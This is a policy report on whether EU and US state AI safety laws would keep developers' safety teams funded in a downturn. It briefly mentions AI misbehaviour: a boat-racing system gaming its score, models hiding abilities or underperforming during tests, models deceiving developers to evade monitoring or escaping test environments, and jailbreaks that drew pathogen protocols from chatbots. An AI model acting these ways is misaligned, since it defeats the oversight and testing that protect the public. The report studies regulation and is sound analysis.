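# Do AI safety laws protect developers' safety work in a downturn?

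## What would a law have to do to protect safety work in a downturn?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also employ people to find, reduce and report the models' risks. They started much of this work voluntarily. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to do some of it, or soon will. In this report, a "mandate" is a legal duty of this kind backed by a sanction, and "required work" is the safety work a developer must do to meet a mandate.

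Supporters of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) argued that a law should protect safety work by making the industry's voluntary commitments binding and putting all large developers on the same footing. The office of the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, presented it this way in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025), and Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, described it in much the same terms. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Wiener's office quoted the senator as saying that voluntary commitments from industry "are not enforceable and rarely work out well". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

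Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that without the law, competition might increasingly push developers to "dial back" their work on safety and disclosure. It also wrote that it and many other developers already followed the practices in the bill. The law therefore probably required little new from Anthropic while binding its rivals, which is a reason to read the endorsement with some care, though the argument does not depend on who makes it.

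That debate was about competition. Nobody in it was discussing a downturn, a period in which developers' revenue or outside funding falls enough to force budget cuts, and no general downturn had occurred by October 2026. Money was still plentiful. Anthropic had announced a $65 billion funding round at a $965 billion valuation and had confidentially filed a draft registration statement, a step towards selling shares to the public. Whether the supporters' claim would also hold when money is short depends a good deal on the kind of safety work.

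### The work at stake

A large developer has roughly seven quite different safety functions, which are teams or activities whose job is to find, reduce or report risks from the company's models.

- Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help somebody do serious harm, for instance whether it gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a briefing for legislators, describes a rough version. Students in a class exercise at MIT got round the safeguards of various chatbots and had four potential pandemic pathogens, with protocols for making them, within an hour.
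- Safeguards and misuse monitoring cover the live product. Engineers train the model to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe, and they look for accounts that keep rephrasing the request.
- Protection of model weights is a security job. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them has the model. Staff limit who can read the files and watch for large transfers out of the company.
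- Incident response begins when something has gone wrong. If a model gets out of its test environment, somebody has to stop it, reconstruct what it did and tell the authorities.
- Risk governance is the decision-making around all this, such as a committee that reads the test results and can hold back a release.
- Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn why it produces a given output. One task is to find an internal signal that separates a sincere answer from a deceptive one.
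- Long-horizon alignment research looks for ways to make future models pursue the goals their developers intend. The Assembly committee's briefing recounts an old example of the problem, a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and collecting points, because that scored better than winning. A researcher here might look for a training method that still works once people can no longer check the model's output themselves.

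Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic's plan for complying with SB 53 covered evaluations for cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, along with mitigations and incident response. A developer needs this kind of work to release its current model and keep it available. Interpretability can also help with a release, but much of its promised value, and nearly all the value of long-horizon research, is for models that do not exist yet.

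### When a developer keeps an activity

A simple condition describes the choice. A developer that cares about its own finances keeps an activity if

V + S > C

where V is the activity's private value, S is the expected sanction that it avoids, and C is its cost.

Private value is what the developer itself gains by winning customers who want assurance before they buy, keeping staff who would otherwise leave, and avoiding scandals. It excludes the benefit to everyone else, which is most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. The sanction term, S, is the penalty multiplied by how much the activity lowers the chance of incurring it. S is zero for work that no law requires. Cost includes salaries, computing power and any delay to a release.

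If Anthropic's description of industry practice is right, V alone exceeds C for most required work in good times, so the mandate changes little. The mandate starts to matter when V falls or C rises, and a downturn can cause both.

Take cost first. Salaries and computing power might even get cheaper in a slump, but every dollar becomes harder to raise. It is tempting to conclude that dear money is what kills slow projects, and the standard economics does not quite support that. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024), in *Research and/or Development?*, set out a model in which a firm divides its money between research, which creates new knowledge, and development, which turns existing knowledge into products. If the cost of funding rises equally for both, the firm does less of each and the ratio between them stays where it was. A long delay before research pays off lowers its share permanently, in good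 years and bad, but a lasting rise in cost does not lower that share any further. (A temporary rise is harder to analyse, and the model leaves open a temporary shift.)

The risk of running out of cash does single out slow projects. Garicano and Steinwender (2016), in *Survive Another Day*, give the argument in a form that fits the V term. A firm puts k into short-term investment, which pays f(k) at once, and z into long-term investment, which pays more, (1 + ρ)f(z), but later. In between, a cash crisis may force the firm to liquidate, and it survives only with probability λ. The firm picks k and z to maximise

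f(k) + βλ(1 + ρ)f(z) − qk − qz

where β discounts the future and q is the price of a unit of investment. With no risk of a crisis, the firm would invest until the last dollar was worth the same in both places. With that risk, the long-term payoff loses a fraction τ of its value:

τ = (1 − λ) + (∂λ/∂k − ∂λ/∂z) · f(z)/f′(z)

The term 1 − λ is the chance that the firm will not survive to receive the project's payoff. The rest of the formula is an extra charge on each dollar left in a slow project, because moving that dollar to a fast project would make the firm more likely to survive. Together they work like a tax on slow projects. Even without the extra charge, a project that costs 10 and would be worth 12 to a surviving firm stops being worthwhile once the chance of survival drops below about 83 per cent.

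The sanction term, S, can also weaken in a slump. Even if a fine is fixed in dollars, a firm that may not survive the year discounts next year's fine just as it discounts next year's research results. The fines are already small. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passage. The bill's fullest duties apply only to developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so one maximum fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A developer whose revenue falls below that threshold escapes those duties a year later, and S falls to zero for the work needed to meet them.

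### What firms cut after 2008

Garicano and Steinwender tested their model on Spanish manufacturers, using a survey of about 1,800 firms a year from 2003 to 2010. They sorted six types of investment by how quickly each loses value and compared types within the same firm and year, so that a drop in sales affecting all types equally would cancel out. After 2008, firms cut the longest-lived type by 17 percentage points more than the shortest-lived, which is equivalent in the model to a tax of about 11 per cent. The pattern appeared in Spanish-owned firms but not in foreign-owned ones, whose parent companies could lend them money. This is good evidence for the tax but weaker evidence about research, because the longest-lived investment in the data is furniture and office equipment, and the shortest-lived is advertising. Average spending on research and development (R&D) fell by only 6.3 per cent,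 a change too small to distinguish from chance, while spending on information technology fell by 37.7 per cent.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe come closer to the choice a developer would face. They used confidential US Census surveys in which about 1,100 public companies reported research separately from development. Some of these companies had a lot of long-term debt falling due in 2008, when refinancing became scarce and expensive. Most of that debt had been arranged years before, so it should have had little to do with how much research a firm wanted to do that year. They compared firms within the same narrow industry and checked that the firms with a lot of debt due were not already following a different trend from the others before the crisis.

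A rise of 0.5 in the ratio of maturing debt to cash, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with an 8 per cent fall in total R&D. Research fell by 14 per cent, while development fell by a statistically insignificant 1.5 per cent. About two-thirds of the saving came from labour costs, and growth in R&D employment was 10 per cent lower. Exposed firms did not make up the shortfall in 2009, and citations to their patents were 16 to 19 per cent lower over the following three to five years.

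A cash shortage reduces research much more than product development, but the reason is less clear than the tax model implies. Firms cut applied research more than basic research, with an estimated effect about 50 per cent larger. If they had simply been dropping whatever paid off last, they should have cut basic research most, because it has no particular product in view. Mezzanotti and Simcoe put more weight on two other explanations. One is that research can be easier to scale down, particularly for firms that already work with outside partners. The other is that firms protect development because a rival will overtake them if they don't.

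The second explanation makes Anthropic's worry about competition relevant again. A developer that is short of cash and afraid of its rivals has two reasons to spend its remaining money on the next model, and it keeps safety work to the extent that the next model needs it. However, Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found that firms cut development when competitors with similar technology had to refinance too. If a general downturn left every AI developer short of cash at once, product work would probably shrink along with research, and the gap between them might be narrower than in the 2008 figures.

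None of these firms was an AI developer, and neither study looked at safety teams. Applying the findings to safety work means treating interpretability and long-horizon work as research, and evaluations and misuse monitoring as closer to development, which seems fair. The US results include information technology companies, which lacked the apparent protection that life-science and chemical firms had. They also suggest that a downturn would affect some developers more than others, since most of the effect came from firms that were already financially weak. A developer with a rich parent company could hold out longer than one that depends on regular funding rounds.

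### Four things a law can fix

To sustain an activity in these conditions, a law has to make S large enough to cover the gap between C and the reduced V, and attach S to the activity itself rather than to a cheaper substitute. Mandates differ a lot in what they attach S to. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Mandate | Example | What it fixes in the budget | What the developer can still cut |
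|---|---|---|---|
| Spend this | Put 5% of R&D spending into safety | A sum or share of money | The quality of the work, and anything above the minimum |
| Do this | Test each new model for help with biological weapons | An activity | The staff, time and computing power behind each test |
| Achieve this | Keep the weights out of reach of a skilled criminal group | A result | Everything beyond the cheapest way to get there |
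| Disclose this | Publish whatever safety tests took place | A document | The work that the document describes |

Only a spending mandate directly sets how much a developer spends on safety, and if it requires a percentage of the budget, that amount falls when the budget shrinks in a downturn. A mandate to achieve a result can be the strongest of the four kinds of mandate if somebody can measure the result, but nobody can measure the results of long-horizon research, at least not within a budget year.

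SB 53 is hard to place in the table. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, a few weeks after the bill was signed, Wiener called it "a transparency law" that is "not mandating what they have to do" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He accepted that a developer could publicly say it had no safety policy, but expected embarrassment to make that rare. On his description, the bill is a pure disclosure mandate that works through reputation (V). But according to the Assembly committee's briefing on the bill as amended on 5 September 2025, large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which is the developer's own written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. On that reading, the bill also requires developers to act, but each developer decides what action to take and could choose a more modest one when money runs short.

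### The worry about what would be left

The same condition also gives the case against relying on mandates. Only required work is protected by S as well as V, so when V shrinks, a manager who must find savings will look first at work that can be cut without legal consequences. Suppose half of a safety budget pays for required work and the whole budget has to fall by 30 per cent. If the required half is untouchable, the other half loses 60 per cent. If the cuts go far enough, the developer still complies with every law but does only the safety work the law requires, and its interpretability and long-horizon researchers are gone.

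Without a mandate, the developer might have cut the evaluators too, so this does not show that the laws harm safety work overall. Mandates might even help the unprotected work a little, because skilled researchers are expensive to replace and a developer that has to keep a core of safety staff can rebuild around them. The worry is that the balance between mandated and unprotected work would shift, and outsiders would have trouble seeing that. Even publicly traded companies usually report a single figure for R&D with no systematic breakdown, which is why Mezzanotti and Simcoe needed confidential Census data to find the cuts of 2008.

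## What safety work do the EU rules require?

The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models specify activities developers must carry out, results they must achieve and documents they must disclose. The rules set no minimum for safety spending. A few clauses mention staff, money and computing power, but how well they would protect safety work in a downturn would depend largely on how the regulator interprets them.

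The EU's AI Act, a binding law, states developers' safety duties in a few lines, and a voluntary code of practice explains them in detail in 40 pages.

### The duties in the Act

In the European Commission's published text, Article 53 covers every company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) in the EU. The company must keep technical documentation on the model, give information to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties are mostly paperwork. The documentation must include the results of the developer's evaluations, but the duty to look for dangerous behaviour comes from Article 55.

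Article 55, in the online edition of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, applies only to models with "systemic risk". This is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers have four further duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
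- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Nothing in the article refers to a developer's safety staff, budget or research.

A model falls under Article 55 if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51, in the European Commission's text, presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations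 for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety section assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

None of these tests depends on revenue, so a developer with a covered model on the EU market stays covered even if its revenue falls. Under California's SB 53, a fall in revenue can exempt a developer from the fullest duties.

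The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

### A voluntary code on top of a binding law

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, and the Commission announced it in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In this report, "the Code" means the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. A "signatory" is a developer that has chosen to follow the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act.

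The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But its opening page states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had followed every measure and still broken the law. Developers can also comply without the Code. Article 55 allows them to rely on a code until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, and a developer that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

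Developers that sign the EU's code of practice get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

The penalty is therefore for breaching Article 55, and following the Code is one way to avoid it. A signatory that abandoned the Code to save money in a downturn would still have the four duties and would have to persuade the Commission that its substitute was adequate. But it would no longer be committed to giving its risk staff appropriate resources, because that commitment is in the Code, not in Article 55.

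Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, counted 26 signatories at the start, but the big American companies named in the first reports were all still on the 2026 list. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter does not currently apply to them.

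Meta declined to sign, and neither it nor the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek appeared on the September list. Article 55 binds them too if they offer a covered model in the EU.

Companies have taken some practical steps since signing the Code. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined an AI Office task force that first met at the end of January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) described how OpenAI had publicly matched its safety work to the Code.

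### What signatories have to do

A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice must first write a safety framework. The framework must define tiers of risk, describe the protections each tier requires, and estimate when a future model will reach the next tier (Samwald et al.). Under Measure 1.3, the signatory must then assess the framework at least every 12 months after a release. It must judge whether its processes will still suit its models over the coming year, and list each time it failed to follow the framework and why.

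The developer must do the assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined, or will undermine, its adherence to the framework. The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and changes in how the developer builds its models. Budget cuts are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and a layoff that left nobody to run the promised tests would seem to qualify. The developer would then need a plan to restore its adherence. If it weakened the framework instead, it would have to explain the change in writing and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

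Before releasing a model, the developer carries out a full risk assessment. It must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations for each of these, and some of the testing must be open-ended to look for behaviour nobody predicted. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could, and reduce the chance that it hides an ability during the test. With limited exceptions, independent outside evaluators must also run tests.

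The developer compares the results with criteria that it wrote itself, adding a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again. This could be the most expensive rule in the Code for a developer that is short of cash, because a blocked release brings in no revenue. The rule also gives such a developer a reason to write lenient criteria, though the developer has to justify them to the AI Office.

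The rules give less detail about the protections themselves. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate" and hold up against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The developer chooses the combination, which might include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, or opening access in stages.

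Commitment 6 deals with theft of the model's weights and comes closest to requiring a result. The developer must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and attackers outside government. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, no existing access to the company and up to €1 million to spend, which is the only budget figure in the Code. Required defences include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, background checks and a security team that responds to alerts, but a developer can replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective.

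Measure 3.5 requires the developer to keep monitoring a model after release until it retires the model, for instance through user feedback, payments to people who report flaws, or watching public forums for signs of misuse. The developer must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to any chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Universities and non-profits still have to find the money for evaluators' salaries themselves, perhaps in the same downturn.

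Under Commitment 7, the developer sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the day of release. The report must justify the decision to proceed and give all relevant evaluation results. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can to some extent judge the tests for themselves. The developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models and updates their reports at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

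The AI Office still depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter late in 2026, The Future Society and other groups argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and evaluation results.

Incident reporting has the firmest deadlines. Under Commitment 9, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or rights. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The developer therefore needs staff available at short notice, even when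 budgets are tight. In November 2026, according to Uuk, the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how they had changed their safety practices in response.

### How much resource is "appropriate"?

Commitment 8 requires a signatory to assign responsibility for systemic risk to particular people, from the board down to operational teams. Measure 8.2 requires the signatory's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to those people. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks from the signatory's models and must include staff, money, computing power and access to information.

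In the opening text of Commitment 8, signatories promise to allocate appropriate resources, so a decision to underfund safety work would break the commitment even if it were properly minuted. Measure 8.2 by itself requires only oversight, which a board could perhaps provide while approving a very small budget.

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, and doesn't mention affordability. A model does not become less dangerous because its developer has lost money. On this reading, a signatory that kept the same models on half the revenue would have to commit the same resources as before, though smaller companies get some relief. This protects safety work better than requiring a fixed percentage of the budget, since that amount would fall as the budget shrank.

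However, the word "necessary" also limits what the clause protects. If a developer dismissed 20 of the 40 people evaluating its models, the AI Office could not object to the cut itself. It would have to show that the remaining 20 could no longer do the job properly, and they might still manage if the developer had automated much of the testing. Measure 8.2 also directs resources to people responsible for risks from the developer's own models, so it does not obviously cover a team working on alignment methods for models several generations away.

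The Code's recitals, which set out its principles, suggest why the drafters fixed no amount. They call for effort to be proportionate to risk, which differs between models. They also call for developers to get credit for reaching equal or better safety more efficiently, and a spending floor would penalise a developer that found a cheaper test. The recitals acknowledge that this work merits "significant investment of time and resources", but no measure in the Code specifies an amount.

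Appendix 3.4 is more specific, though only about the teams that run the full evaluations. Each team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. As indications of that, Samwald and colleagues list a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The team must also have:

- adequate access to the model, including its internal activations and a version with few safeguards where appropriate;
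- information such as training data and past test results;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests;
- adequate computing budgets, with room for long runs and repeats;
- adequate staffing and engineering support.

Only the item on time includes a number. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods. This makes it harder to rush a release, but it measures calendar time rather than effort. A developer could cut its evaluation team from 12 people to three, reducing the labour from 240 person-days to 60, and still give its evaluators the suggested 20 days. To object, the AI Office would have to argue that three people were not "adequate staffing".

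Measure 7.3 requires the model report to describe the access and other resources that the developer gave to its internal evaluation teams and to outside evaluators. If one report described 12 evaluators and the next described three, an official could point to the drop and ask why. People outside government might not find out, because the summary that a developer publishes needs only high-level descriptions of the results and protections. The measure also does not cover spending on other safety work, so a developer could report a stable evaluation team while closing its interpretability group.

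In a separate clause on incident response, signatories commit to resources appropriate for the severity of the incident and the degree to which their model was involved. This standard works reasonably well after an incident, but it gives little guidance on how many response staff to keep in a year without one.

### "At least state of the art"

For some activities, the Code sets a quality standard, which is harder to cut back than a headcount. Samwald and colleagues distinguish two levels. "Best practice" is what developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks at a given time. The "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", so a developer cannot meet this higher standard just by copying what its competitors generally do.

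The framework, evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimates and the techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities must all be state of the art. Monitoring, safety mitigations and security need only be "appropriate" or "adequate", but according to one recital, appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art too, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The whole field sets the standard, so a developer cannot lower it by cutting its own budget. If a university group publishes a better way to catch models that underperform on purpose, signatories may have to adopt it even in a year of layoffs, and their compliance costs could rise while revenue falls. But if every developer and university cut back, the forefront would advance more slowly and keeping up would get cheaper. The definition leaves open who, if anyone, has to do the research that advances the forefront.

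The "state of the art" standard is vague because no official list records which methods currently qualify. Signatories must keep a justification for the methods they choose and show it to the AI Office on request, so how strictly the standard applies in practice depends on whether officials know the field well enough to challenge a weak justification.

### Which duties continue without a new model?

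A developer in financial trouble might release fewer models as well as spend less on each. Its standing duties, which apply continuously or on a fixed schedule, would continue. Its release-triggered duties, which arise only when it releases a new or substantially changed model, would mostly pause until the next release. The detailed requirements in Appendix 3.4 cover full evaluations, so they would protect a safety team least at a developer that had stopped releasing models. Measure 8.2, a much vaguer commitment to provide appropriate resources, would still apply.

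| Activity | Clause | Standing or release-triggered | Does the clause mention resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Measures 1.1–1.4 | Both: in place before release, then assessed at least every 12 months | No |
| Full evaluations, internal and external | Measure 3.2, Appendix 3 | Release-triggered, and repeated after material changes; lighter tests are standing | Yes: qualified teams, time, computing power, staffing and engineering |
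| Monitoring after release | Measure 3.5 | Standing until the model is retired | Only free model access for outside evaluators |
| Decision whether to proceed | Measures 4.1–4.2 | Mainly release-triggered, but also covers development and use | No |
| Safety mitigations | Measure 5.1 | Standing | No |
| Security of weights | Commitment 6, Appendix 4 | Standing until the weights are published or deleted | A security team, but no budget |
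| Model report | Commitment 7 | Release-triggered, with six-monthly updates for the most capable models if they change | Yes: a description of evaluators' resources |
| Risk governance | Commitment 8 | Standing | Yes: "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power |
| Incident reporting | Commitment 9 | Standing, with deadlines that start when the developer learns of its model's involvement | Yes: appropriate to the incident |

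## What safety work do California, New York and Illinois require?

The three state laws leave much more to developers than the EU's rules do. Each requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but none sets a standard the framework must meet. California's law, SB 53, came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording.

### What a framework must cover

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in revenue that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

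The enacted text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations when the tests show a potential for catastrophic risk;
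4. reviewing the tests and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens;
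10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than the EU's "systemic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, which EU signatories must always assess, is not on the list. A developer could close its manipulation team without breaching SB 53, unless it had promised the team's work in its own framework.

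Senator Wiener remarked that a developer could publicly say it had no safety policy. That is closer to the truth for any single subject in the framework than for the framework as a whole. For example, a developer that wrote "we use outside evaluators when our own staff request it" would have described its approach to third parties, and no clause requires a better approach.

No clause refers to the number of people, the money or the computing power behind the safety work. The ninth subject, internal governance, comes closest, but a developer could cover it by describing a committee. A developer that has signed the EU's Code might copy the Code's promise of "appropriate" resources into the framework it publishes for California. California's Attorney General could then enforce that promise too, until the developer removed it.

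### Reports to the public and the state

A large developer must follow its framework at all times and review it at least once a year. SB 53's main public report is due only by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. A developer whose framework calls for two tests therefore reports on two tests. If no outside evaluators took part, the developer must disclose that, but it can still release the model.

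In a second report, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This could matter in a downturn, because a developer that postpones a release to save money may still use the unreleased model for its own programming and research. However, the developer only has to summarise assessments it has made, so it may have nothing to send for a quarter without one. How often it has to assess internal use depends on what it wrote under the tenth subject.

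All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
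- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the first of these, a developer would not have to report a theft of its weights if nobody was hurt, whereas the EU's Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline for reporting deception starts when the developer discovers it, which will happen only if somebody is looking for it. SB 53 doesn't require any particular amount of monitoring beyond what the developer's framework promises, so a developer that laid off most of its monitoring staff might have fewer incidents to report.

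Finally, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A company that had dismissed half of its evaluators could not tell customers that its testing was unchanged, but between releases it usually would not have to disclose the dismissals.

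### Enforceable promises that the developer can rewrite

Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own safety policy faced bad publicity. Now the Attorney General can sue a large developer for a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its framework. The California legislature turned the industry's voluntary promises into legal duties without having to decide what developers should promise.

Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to fix good rules in advance, and that developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state should trust developers to design their own practices and concentrate on verifying what they claim. They also list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it puts the law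 into practice, which is important because a developer is less likely to violate a commitment that is vague. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

The law gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises "suitable" testing, rather than four weeks of testing, can hardly break its promise, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording even in a good year.

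A developer can withdraw a specific promise it has made. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. The text sets no standard for the justification, so "we can no longer afford this" would apparently be enough. (A developer that claimed the science had moved on when it was really saving money might breach the ban on misleading statements.) An EU signatory must also explain its changes, and its weaker framework must still satisfy the Code's requirements on evaluations, security and resources. In California, the only minimum is that the framework address the ten subjects.

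In the condition V + S > C, SB 53 makes S positive for every promised activity, but the developer can return S to zero by deleting the promise. Only V then remains, which includes the embarrassment of publishing the deletion. That embarrassment could deter a single struggling company whose rivals kept their promises. If several developers trimmed their frameworks within the same few months of a general downturn, each would probably attract less attention.

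### What a developer could soften

Suppose a framework contains this invented clause: "Before every release, at least six specialists will spend four weeks testing whether the model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon."

A developer short of money could lawfully replace it with "Before every release, we will test whether the model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, using methods we consider suitable." The developer would publish the new version and a reason for the change. Two people could then run the test in a week.

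The developer could not leave the original clause in place and send two people for a week, because that would breach its own framework. It also could not report that six specialists had done the work. It probably could not delete biological weapons from the framework altogether, because the framework must cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the definition of that risk names such weapons.

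If the developer ran the smaller test in March and changed the clause in April, the test would still have broken the old promise. But SB 53 does not clearly require a developer to announce a weaker rule before relying on it, because the 30 days for publishing a change seem to start when the developer makes the change. A developer could adopt the weaker clause on 1 March, release a model on 15 March after the smaller test, and publish the new framework on 31 March. Until then, its website would still show the promise of six specialists. The Attorney General might call that misleading, and the developer would have to summarise the test it actually ran in its release report.

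### Who can speak up

A developer's own staff are the people most likely to know if it breaks a promise. SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code for "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for help with biological weapons would almost certainly qualify, as would an incident responder. An interpretability researcher might not, and an alignment researcher who works on future models has an even weaker claim. Employees outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

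A developer may not punish a covered employee for giving certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Journalists are not on this list. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who complained, and share the complaints with directors and officers at least quarterly.

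If an employee shows that a protected complaint contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief before it decides the case and can make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees.

The rules protect an employee who reveals that promised tests have stopped, but they do not protect that person's job from genuine layoffs, or the team's budget. A budget cut can be a legitimate, independent reason for dismissal. If a developer closes a 30-person evaluation team to save money, and one of the 30 had complained, the company can cite the other 29 dismissals as evidence that the complaint was not the reason. Dismissing only the person who complained would be much harder to defend. A cut can also weaken the protection indirectly, because fewer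 covered employees remain to notice a violation.

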